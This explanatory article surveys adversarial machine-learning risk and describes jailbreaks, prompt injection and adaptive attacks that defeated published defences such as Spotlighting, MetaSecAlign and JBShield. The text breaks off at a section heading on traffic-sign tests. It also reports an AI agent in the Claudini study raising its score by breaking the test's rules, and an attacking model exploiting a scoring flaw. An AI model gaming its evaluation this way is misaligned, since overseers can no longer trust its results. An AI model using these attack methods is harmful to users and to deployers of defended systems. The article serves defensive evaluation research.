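# Reassessing adversarial machine-learning risk as attacks, capabilities and deployment conditions change

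## How an attack-risk estimate is built, and why it goes out of date

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, not from rules a programmer wrote, and someone who knows how it learned, or who keeps trying inputs, can often make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks based on altered inputs back to 1988. Work on spam filters followed in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks.

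Organisations that want to know how well their machine-learning systems resist attack are usually given a robustness claim, which states that a system withstands a given class of attack to a given degree. The claim describes the attacks the testers tried, the model they tested and the conditions of use at the time, any of which can change soon afterwards.

### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. One research group printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. Gmail's spam filter kept learning from incoming mail, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt it so that their later messages would get through. In model extraction, the attacker steals from a model by sending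 it many queries and using the answers to build a working copy or recover some of its inner details, as researchers did with several online prediction services.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought further kinds. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent, a safeguard being any measure against harmful use, such as refusal training, filters or access limits. In one familiar sort, the user asks the chatbot to play a character who has no restrictions. With prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Instructions hidden in material that the model reads turn it against its user's wishes. An assistant that handles someone's email, for instance, opens a message from a stranger and, because of a line buried in it, forwards private correspondence to the stranger's address. (NIST uses the term more broadly and calls this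 form indirect prompt injection.)

The success rate of each of these attacks depends on who is attacking. A threat model states the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the system fully, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can send queries and see answers but knows little or nothing else. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how the system performs in the worst case.

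The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Suppose testers put 100 forbidden requests to a chatbot, ten times each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. If those 50 successes fall on 20 different requests, the rate per request is 20%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge the rate by a factor of four.

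How the testers chose their attacks matters at least as much. A static test uses a fixed collection of known attacks, not altered for the system under test. It takes little effort to run and allows a fair comparison between this year's model and last year's. But a developer can do well on it by blocking exactly what is in the collection, so a system with a good score may still have almost no resistance to an attacker who has studied it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers in the field have a history of publishing defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them, and they want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

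### From success rate to risk

A success rate is still not a risk. A lock that anyone can pick in a minute poses little risk if nobody tries it, or if the shed behind it is empty. For a given period, the risk from an attack is roughly

number of attempts × chance of success × harm beyond the attacker's baseline.

The attacker's baseline is what an attacker could already do with other available tools. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts in a year to get a chatbot's help with some fraud, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victims $500. If the same people could have caused $400 of each $500 loss with a free program, the chatbot adds $100 of harm per success, or 10,000 × 0.01 × $100 = $10,000 a year. Leaving out the baseline would raise the estimate to $50,000.

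Published schemes resemble this expression but do not match it. NIST measures risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a scoring method for system owners who are not specialists in attacks, multiplies an attack's feasibility for a particular attacker, its success rate in earlier studies, and the damage it would do. It has no separate term for the number of attempts or for the baseline. Omitting them is reasonable for a company ranking the threats to its own product, but it makes the method less useful for deciding whether a chatbot makes the world more dangerous, or what happens when ten times as many people get access to it.

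Scores from the *FRAME* method can also go out of date, because its success rates come from a collection of published attacks. Of the publications in the collection, 56% concern computer vision, and when the method finds no close match for a system, it uses looser ones. The data is extracted automatically, and Shapira and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.8 when they checked 50 records by hand. They designed the collection so that its owners can update it regularly, but between updates every score is based on the attacks known at the last one.

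The multiplication is mainly a way to organize the estimate, since the terms influence one another. An attack that becomes profitable draws more attackers. In the second half of 2020, when American states were paying out pandemic unemployment benefits, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification. If one in a thousand had succeeded, a rate invented here for illustration, the attempts would have produced more than 80 false identities. Even a careful laboratory test of the same system could not have shown how many attempts there would be.

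The expression is most useful for sorting changes by the term they move.

| Change | Term it mainly moves | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New attack methods | Chance of success | Up |
| Cheaper attacks | Number of attempts | Up |
| Stronger models | Harm beyond the baseline | Up |
| New dependencies (tools, data sources, third-party components) | Chance of success and harm | Up |
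| Wider access | Number of attempts, sometimes chance of success | Up |
| Better tools available elsewhere | Harm beyond the baseline | Down, with exceptions |

An attack can come to need less computation without becoming more effective. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) examines a standard attack on image classifiers, which changes an image step by step to increase the model's error while keeping the total change within a set limit. The usual advice is to allow at least 1,000 steps per image. When the attack fails on an image, however, the steps often start to repeat in a loop, and continuing cannot change the result. Stopping at the loop saved up to 96% of the computation and left the measured robustness unchanged. Testers benefit most, though an attacker with many possible targets can also use this to give up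 early on those where the attack is failing. Real attackers may need even less computation. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had mostly used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

New dependencies deserve two entries in the table because they affect both an attack's chance of success and the harm it causes. A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so each new data source raises the chance of success by giving attackers another place to hide instructions. A tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter raises the harm because it lets a hijacked model act.

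Better tools elsewhere are the one change in the table that can lower the estimate. If a free program now does most of what the chatbot could do for a fraudster, the chatbot adds less harm. The estimate falls only because this system contributes less; the fraudster is no worse off, and the public may well be less safe. The estimate can also rise. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attacks developed on a model with open weights (parameters published for anyone to download, run and alter) can also work on closed models, which outsiders can only query. One release can therefore raise the chance that an attack succeeds while reducing the harm the system adds. In the fraud example, if a new free model triples the chance of success to 3% and halves the added harm to $50, the yearly figure rises from $10,000 to $15,000.

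### Tested and certified robustness

Testers spend most of their effort estimating an attack's chance of success. For image classifiers, a precise measure is robust accuracy, which Doldo and colleagues define as the share of images that a model classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every permitted change. Having to account for every permitted change makes this share hard to compute. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing it for a neural network is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method stays practical in all cases as networks grow. Researchers can instead narrow the range it falls in by finding upper and lower bounds.

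Suppose a classifier gets all 1,000 of its test images right when nobody interferes. Attack A fools it on 400 of them, so its tested robustness is 60%. Attack B fools it on 100 more, which lowers the figure to 50%. Someone also produces a proof that, for 350 of the images, no change within a stated limit can alter the model's correct answer. If the proof is sound, and it and both attacks use the same limit, those 350 must be among the 500 on which both attacks failed. The true robustness on these images is therefore between 35% and 50%. The remaining 150 images are undecided, because no attack has yet fooled the model on them and no proof rules one out.

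The tested robustness figure can therefore fall but not rise, as long as the model, the test images and the threat model stay fixed. Attack C may add to the images on which the model fails, but it cannot remove any, because the changes that fooled the model before still fool it. This applies to the combined results of all the attacks, not to each new paper's results. A team that runs only attack C and succeeds on 200 images might report a robustness of 80%, which a careless reader might mistake for an improvement on 50%.

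How far the figure will fall has to be measured, and sometimes it falls only slightly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Doldo and colleagues report that the plain step-by-step attack typically comes within 1% of the result from a battery of attacks that needs far more computation. This is some reassurance for a threat model that researchers have studied for years, but it cannot rule out an attack that nobody has yet invented.

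A proof can set a floor under a model's accuracy that new attacks don't lower. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives a theorem showing that, under its assumptions, the model's expected accuracy stays at or above the certified figure however an attacker alters the inputs within the limit. A better proof technique can raise this floor, say from 350 images to 420. Research therefore lowers the tested figure and raises the certified figure for an unchanged model, and both changes reflect better knowledge of it. The theorem applies only to the original distribution of inputs, so the floor needs measuring again if users start sending a different mix of pictures.

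One common way of getting a certificate is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote among the model's answers. The more lopsided the vote, the bigger the change an attacker would need to overturn it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the guaranteed radius as

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, p₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius comes to about 0.32. Because the vote is a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty, and it applies to the voting system, not to the bare model inside it.

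Measured robustness and certified accuracy are easy to mismatch. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares them for a detector of network attacks, and measured robustness was higher in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. This is the expected order, since certified accuracy is meant to be a lower bound. But the attacks had a limit on the change to any single feature, while the proof limits the total distance across all features. If an attacker changes 100 features by the same small amount, the total distance is ten times that amount, well outside a certificate of the same nominal size. The measured figure also counts only inputs that the detector originally classified correctly, whereas the certified figure counts all inputs. The paper therefore calls the result a consistency check and not a proof. It attributes the wide margin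 to the small number of noisy copies, 200 per input. That may be right, but the attackers prepared their inputs on a substitute model, which may have weakened the attacks, and a weak attack would also leave a wide margin.

Cullen and colleagues make the more basic objection that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, not a correct one. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same answer, always with 75% of the vote. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. This is why the example above counted only images with both a correct answer and a proof. Cullen and colleagues even suggest that today's certificates may give users more security theatre than security. That seems too harsh on the mathematics, though fair as a criticism of how people interpret the word "guarantee".

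A proof also loses its relevance when the threat model changes, even though it remains true. A certificate against small changes to pixels usually does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture, and it does not cover poisoned training data at all. Changing the model has a similar effect, because earlier tests and proofs describe a version that is no longer in use. Companies often compress a model to run on a phone by storing its parameters at lower precision, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that the extra rounding error can weaken its robustness.

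Most of today's AI systems have no proven lower bound of this kind. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers have, and that defences tend to be empirical, adopted because they appear to work. A chatbot's developer therefore normally has only the upper bound.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate sounds safer than it is when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

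1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the expected number of successes is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The expected number belongs in the risk expression when every success does new damage, as with fraudulent claims, and the 63% probability belongs there when one success is enough to cause the harm, as when a secret leaks.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. If a chatbot always gives the same reply to the same words, sending one failed prompt 100 times achieves nothing, and the chance of success stays at 1%. If half of all forbidden requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request is about 43%. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better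 chance than the formula gives, because p rises as they learn. Many black-box attacks on classifiers use each answer to choose the next query, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They also caution that current evaluations may miss what an attacker could find with "more time, resourcing, or luck".

A risk estimate should account for any rate limit, a cap on how many requests a user can send in a given time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to 10 attempts a day has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once that day. Raising the limit to 100 increases that chance to 63%, even though the model and the available attacks haven't changed. To allow 1,000 attempts a day at the same 63% risk, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about 0.1%. A limit on each account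 provides less protection, since an attacker with ten accounts limited to 10 attempts each can still make 100 attempts a day. It helps mainly where new accounts are hard to get, or where the delay gives the provider time to notice the attacker and act.

### Review cycles and triggers

Vassilev and colleagues write that assessments of AI models hold for "a particular moment in time" and may change if somebody develops a new attack, the developer collects more data after training, or the model becomes more capable. An organisation can decide when to reassess by setting a review cycle, which is the fixed interval at which it repeats an assessment. It can also set triggers, which are named events or measurements that require a new assessment before the next scheduled one.

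A company might assess its email assistant every January, then in March let it open attachments and send replies on its own. If the company reviews only on schedule, it will rely for another ten months on an estimate that describes an assistant that could do neither. It would reassess in March if it also required a review after adding "any new tool or data source". With annual reviews alone, changes that arrive at random times wait six months on average to be examined.

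Triggers have the opposite weakness, because somebody has to notice the event. That is easy for changes the company makes itself, such as a new model version, an added tool, or a higher rate limit, and the company can write the review into its approval process. Outside changes are much harder to notice, because nobody notifies the company when an attack becomes cheaper or when a free program starts to offer something that only the company's product used to offer. A trigger for these changes has to name something that staff measure, such as the success rate of a fresh adaptive test. If nobody measures it, the company will find out at the next scheduled review or from an attacker.

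## Published defences that failed when they were attacked again

Published defences give the clearest evidence of how much a robustness estimate can change when only the attacks change. The developers state a threat model and report a robustness figure, and other researchers then attack the same system under the same rules, so the two results can be compared. In the cases below, the second figure was usually much worse. Researchers probably choose to re-attack defences they expect to break, so these cases are better evidence of how large the error can be than of how common it is.

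### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

The standard attacks on image classifiers rely on the gradient, which shows, for each pixel, how much the model's error would grow if that pixel changed slightly. The attacker follows the gradient, changing the image in small steps until the model gives a wrong answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many defences had made the gradient useless to attackers without making the classifier much harder to fool, an effect they called obfuscated gradients. Images that fool the classifier still exist under these defences, and an attacker who has another way to search for them can find them.

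A defence can spoil the gradient in several ways. If it rounds off pixel values, small changes to the image may have no measurable effect. If it alters the image at random, each gradient is correct only for one random draw. A very long chain of computation can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode. Athalye and colleagues developed a way round each of these problems and examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted an attacker who knew the system fully, but none had a certificate. Seven relied on such obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's developers had set.

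| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under attack, in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |

The developers of random resizing considered an attack that accounted for more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Such an attack later reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

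Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model to classify attacked images correctly. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the combination, it kept 30% accuracy. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, and they could not push its accuracy below the figure its own developers had claimed. They attribute the difference to the combination's training images, which came from a comparatively weak attack. That weak attack had also made the defence look better than it was.

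Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that random guessing finds successful attacks where following the gradient does not. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that some defences with obfuscated gradients do not show the usual signs, so passing the checklist does not rule out the problem.

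By 2020 most researchers accepted that a new defence needed to be tested with adaptive attacks, and many developers ran these tests themselves, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the defences they examined, which were recent work from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning for each defence.

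Other researchers tried to make at least part of the re-testing routine. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a battery of attacks that need no tuning by hand. RobustBench, a benchmark from the same year, uses a standard test to compare image classifiers. Developers have little reason to tune an attack well when its success would ruin their own result, and a standard re-test removes this common source of error. AutoAttack also runs a new search against each model, which makes it a harder test than a list of old attacks. But the battery stays the same when a defence is unusual, and the thirteen cases suggest that some defences will need attacks designed specifically for them. By 2025, later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against altered images to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

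### Twelve language-model defences

Many researchers who turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider the testing of language-model defences worse than that of image classifiers a decade earlier. They re-tested twelve defences and got past all of them, with an attack success rate above 90% for most, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

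They considered white-box access, black-box access that shows the model's score for each possible answer, and black-box access that shows only the final answer.

The attacks were of four kinds: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and people working by hand. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the promising ones to propose better ones. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model has five tries at a case, over 32 sessions, and its parameters change as it learns what works. In the search version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the search stops after at most 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods is fundamentally new. They tuned the methods to each defence and gave them a large budget.

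| Kind of defence | How it should work | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers keep the model on the user's task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | The model learns to resist examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector blocks suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor about 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
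| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The MELON defence runs the assistant a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions again. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with the paper and the code. A developer who tested only against uninformed attackers would therefore have understated the success rate by about a fifth.

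The human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an AI assistant to come across during its work, watched what the assistant did, and tried again. Participants beat every challenge. The automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Three participants each tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

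Most submissions in the contest failed. When Spotlighting protected GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, fewer than one submission in 100 succeeded. That low rate makes the defence look strong, but it looks broken if one counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. At a success rate of 0.4%, the lower of the two measured for that model, 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success.

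### The gap between 1% and 95%

Nasr and colleagues tested two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles tasks such as email and calendar entries. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

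Both figures depend on the model. The 1% is the static attack's success rate against Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, an open model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting gave almost no benefit there even against the easier attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive search succeeded only 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75% when the model had no added defence. Nasr and colleagues write that these prompting defences bring no improvement over the undefended model, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger search budget to produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini too. This is plausible because results vary a good deal between runs of the search, but they did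 not test it.

GPT-5 Mini also shows why testing against a fixed set of old attacks overstates robustness. With no added defence, it resisted the static attack every time, but the search succeeded in three cases out of four. Someone who saw only the static result might conclude that the model needed no further protection.

Part of the gap arises because developers can train a model or adjust a filter to block the specific attacks in the collection. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of attacks in the re-test. Attackers deliberately look for cases unlike those in the collection. In most other uses of machine learning, new cases tend to resemble old ones, so a system that has partly memorised its examples still does reasonably well.

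A score on a fixed list of attacks is also an average, but an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a filter blocks all 200 attacks in a public collection, for a perfect static score, and 95% of the other wordings an attacker might think of. If the attacker tries 50 new wordings and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 92%. An adaptive search may need far fewer attempts. Against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 14 queries.

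Scores on a static test can improve from year to year while systems become no harder to attack. The attacks in the test were collected because they worked on earlier models, and developers have since had the chance to block them. A company that repeats the same test at each annual review may see steady progress for this reason alone.

### What the re-test leaves open

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much it would cost. Their figures therefore give a determined attacker's chance of success, not the number of such attackers. A filter that fails against a tuned search may still stop most people who copy an old jailbreak from a website, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this. Their search also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which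 an attacker outside the company might not get.

The figures are not comparable across all the defences because the benchmarks, attack methods and definitions of success differ, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is a better defence than StruQ. PIGuard looks stronger than the other filters, which faced the same search on the same tasks, but it also made the assistant less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard. A filter that blocks this much legitimate work will stop some attacks even if it is poor at detecting them.

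The study mainly examined defences one at a time, whereas companies often combine several. It also ran the search against MetaSecAlign paired with other defences, and the search succeeded 99% of the time with Spotlighting, 84% with MELON and 64% with PIGuard. It succeeded 61% of the time against PIGuard with an ordinary Llama model of the same size, which lacked MetaSecAlign's special training, so adding MetaSecAlign to PIGuard brought no visible gain. These pairs still fall well short of the layered safeguards of a commercial chatbot, which other testers have examined directly.

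The twelve failures do not show that every possible defence against prompt injection is weak, because Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the assistant plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. They excluded these systems because hidden instructions cannot alter a plan that already exists, so their attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only a limited range of tasks, however, since an assistant often has to read something before it can know what to do next.

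### Automating the re-test

Only a few specialists used to repeat attacks on published defences, so a defence could keep its published figure for years because none of them had re-tested it. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own, might change this by doing the re-testing, but they might equally do the same work for attackers.

Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether agents could break defences for image classifiers. The agent receives the code of a defence, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may change them. It succeeds if it brings the classifier's accuracy below half its original value. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, for which known defences were rewritten to make them easy to analyse.

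The best agent on the real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and broke 11 of the 51 defences (about 21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises, 18 of 24 (75%), but fewer of the real defences, although the paper reports both six and nine. A test on tidy exercises alone would have exaggerated what these agents could do in practice.

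Even so, the attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At $0.51 each, attacking all 51 real defences with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $26, or $3 to $4 for each one broken. This excludes the computer and the considerable effort of building the agent, though that effort is needed only once.

The failures had a lot to do with old software. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. Human testers have a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, usually because of outdated or undocumented components. They ended up with defences from 46 papers. A robustness claim can therefore go without retesting because nobody can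 get the system to run any more, and the lack of a successful attack is then no evidence that the claim was right.

The agents also struggled where Tramèr and colleagues would have predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22 of them, but many of those gradients were useless for an attack. The agent never correctly identified a remedy for obfuscated gradients, a problem that Athalye and colleagues had solved by hand in 2018. These results come from models that are now well out of date, so they should not serve as an estimate of what current agents can do.

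*Claudini* (2026), a more recent study, uses an AI agent to write programs that search for jailbreaks of language models, rather than to write the jailbreaks itself. The agent runs each program with a fixed amount of computation, looks at the results and tries to improve the program. It started from more than 30 published attack methods. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, and a revised version of the paper adds runs with other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

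One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that serves as a safeguard classifier. The agent developed its programs on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The best published method got 19 of the 40 past the classifier (48%). The agent's best program got 32 past it (80%), and a separate run that started from scratch reached 75%. An estimate of the same classifier's failure rate based on the best published attack would have been a little over half the rate found after a few more rounds of automated work.

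The other main experiment tested whether the programs would work on a defence they had not been developed against. The agents developed them on smaller, unrelated models, where the task was to make the model produce random sequences of text. The researchers then used the best programs for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. These programs succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the top result was 92%.

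MetaSecAlign has three published failure rates from about a year of work: 2% from its developers, 96% from Nasr and colleagues and 100% from *Claudini*. The rates are not directly comparable. The *Claudini* attack had full access to the model's parameters and only had to make the model output one particular word, whereas the 96% came from a search that made an assistant carry out unwanted actions. Even so, the later results make the 2% an unreliable basis for planning.

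*Claudini* compares attacks that use the same amount of computation, so its results show that attacks can be made stronger without more computation, but not that the same attacks can be run with less. Using an agent does save expert labour, because it can work through 100 versions of a program with little supervision. The researchers have also released the programs, so others can use them without repeating the search.

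Developers may gain more than attackers, at least at first, because the new programs need white-box access, and only the developer of a closed model has that. With open weights, both sides have the same access. *Claudini* did not test whether its attacks carry over from open models to commercial chatbots.

The results also somewhat weaken the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but they do not refute it. The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one of the published methods, its best result on the random-text task was far worse, even though it could search the internet. The task also came with a clear score to improve, whereas a person attacking an unfamiliar defence must first work out why the usual attack is failing. Agents seem able to do much of the tuning, but there is little evidence so far that they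 can work out why an attack fails.

Automated re-testing also needs some supervision. Late in one run, when Claude had run out of real improvements, it began to raise its score by breaking the rules of the test, for instance by using inputs longer than the budget allowed. This improved its score on the practice request but not its success on new requests. Nasr and colleagues also had an attacking model that learned to exploit a flaw in their scoring, and they checked all successful attacks by hand. Without such checks, an automated re-test could wrongly show that a sound defence had failed.

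*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive an automated attack of this kind. This seems reasonable for defences whose developers can supply white-box access and a clear measure of success. The minimum is also likely to rise as attacking agents improve from year to year.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

A failed re-test can also lead to a repair. JBShield is a defence that examines the numbers a language model computes internally while it reads a prompt. It flags the prompt only if it finds both a strong signal associated with harmful content and a strong signal associated with jailbreaks. Its developers reported that a common type of search-based attack never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, even when they adjusted the search to weaken the harmful-content signal.

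Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that the developers neither described this adjusted search in detail nor released a program for it, so outsiders could not judge how hard a test it was. Derya and Sunar began with a search designed only to stop the model from refusing. It succeeded 1% to 6% of the time, and a team that stopped there might have taken this as confirmation of the original claim.

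They then tuned the search to the detector. JBShield raises an alarm only when it detects both signals, so an attack can avoid detection by keeping one of them weak. A search that only kept one signal weak succeeded in up to 50% of cases, and one that also worked against the model's refusals reached 53.4%. These percentages count only the prompts for which the search produced a candidate attack. In the strongest setting, it produced one for 88 of 100 prompts and succeeded on about 47. JBShield also has a second stage that tries to steer the model back towards safe answers, which reduced the success rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

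Derya and Sunar next recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of example prompts and attacked each version again. The attack success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the weakness lay in the design and better settings would not remove it.

The replacement detector takes 15 measurements across three layers of the model and the last five tokens of the prompt. It compares the pattern with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, and flags anything that resembles neither. Plain harmful requests can pass this check because the model should refuse them on its own. An attacker now has to make the whole pattern look normal while suppressing the refusal, and these two aims conflict. With the threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms, the new detector caught all 164 prompts it was tested on from the attack on JBShield. At 1% false alarms, it caught 81%.

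Derya and Sunar also attacked their own defence, with full knowledge of how it worked. The best search succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. In the risk expression, the new design reduces the chance of success and may also reduce the number of attempts, because each one takes more computation. The second benefit is less durable because computation tends to get cheaper.

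The repair weakened protection against some existing attacks. The new detector caught 72% of the prompts from AutoDAN, an older jailbreak method, where JBShield had caught 97%. For PAIR, which produces natural-sounding prompts, it caught 58%, compared with JBShield's 77%. JBShield had examples of each kind of attack and the new detector uses none, so the new detector may hold up better against new methods. But a company that switched would lose some protection against existing attacks in exchange for protection against one tuned to its old defence.

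The 7% figure comes from one small model and a search limited to 600 steps per prompt. Most failed attempts used nearly all of their steps, while successful ones typically finished early, which suggests that running the same search for longer would add little. A different search might do much better. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences whose developers had also tested them with adaptive attacks, so the figure for JBShield's replacement should stay provisional until somebody else has tried to break that defence.

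## Traffic-sign attacks that weakened on commercial cars

A new test can also lower a risk estimate. Attacks on road signs looked alarming in the laboratory, but the best-known ones mostly failed when researchers tried them on commercial cars. A different kind of sign attack later did much better on such cars, so the risk estimate for that kind has gone up.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a graffiti-like pattern. The classifier they attacked misread the sign, for instance as a 45 mph speed limit, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They warned that such stickers could have severe consequences for self-driving cars without making people suspicious, and *Wired*, *Fortune* and other outlets reported on the work.

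The car in this experiment only carried the camera. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers and designed the stickers with full knowledge of them. The classifiers also worked on pictures cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, a task called detection. Critics objected almost at once. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) photographed altered stop signs from several distances and found that most stopped fooling a standard detector, especially from further away. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made a similar objection, but the sticker group soon extended its method to detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

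*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised an objection that didn't depend on success rates. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. These methods are the baseline for comparison, and they take far less skill than designing stickers. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs even when nobody is attacking them.

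### The re-test on four cars

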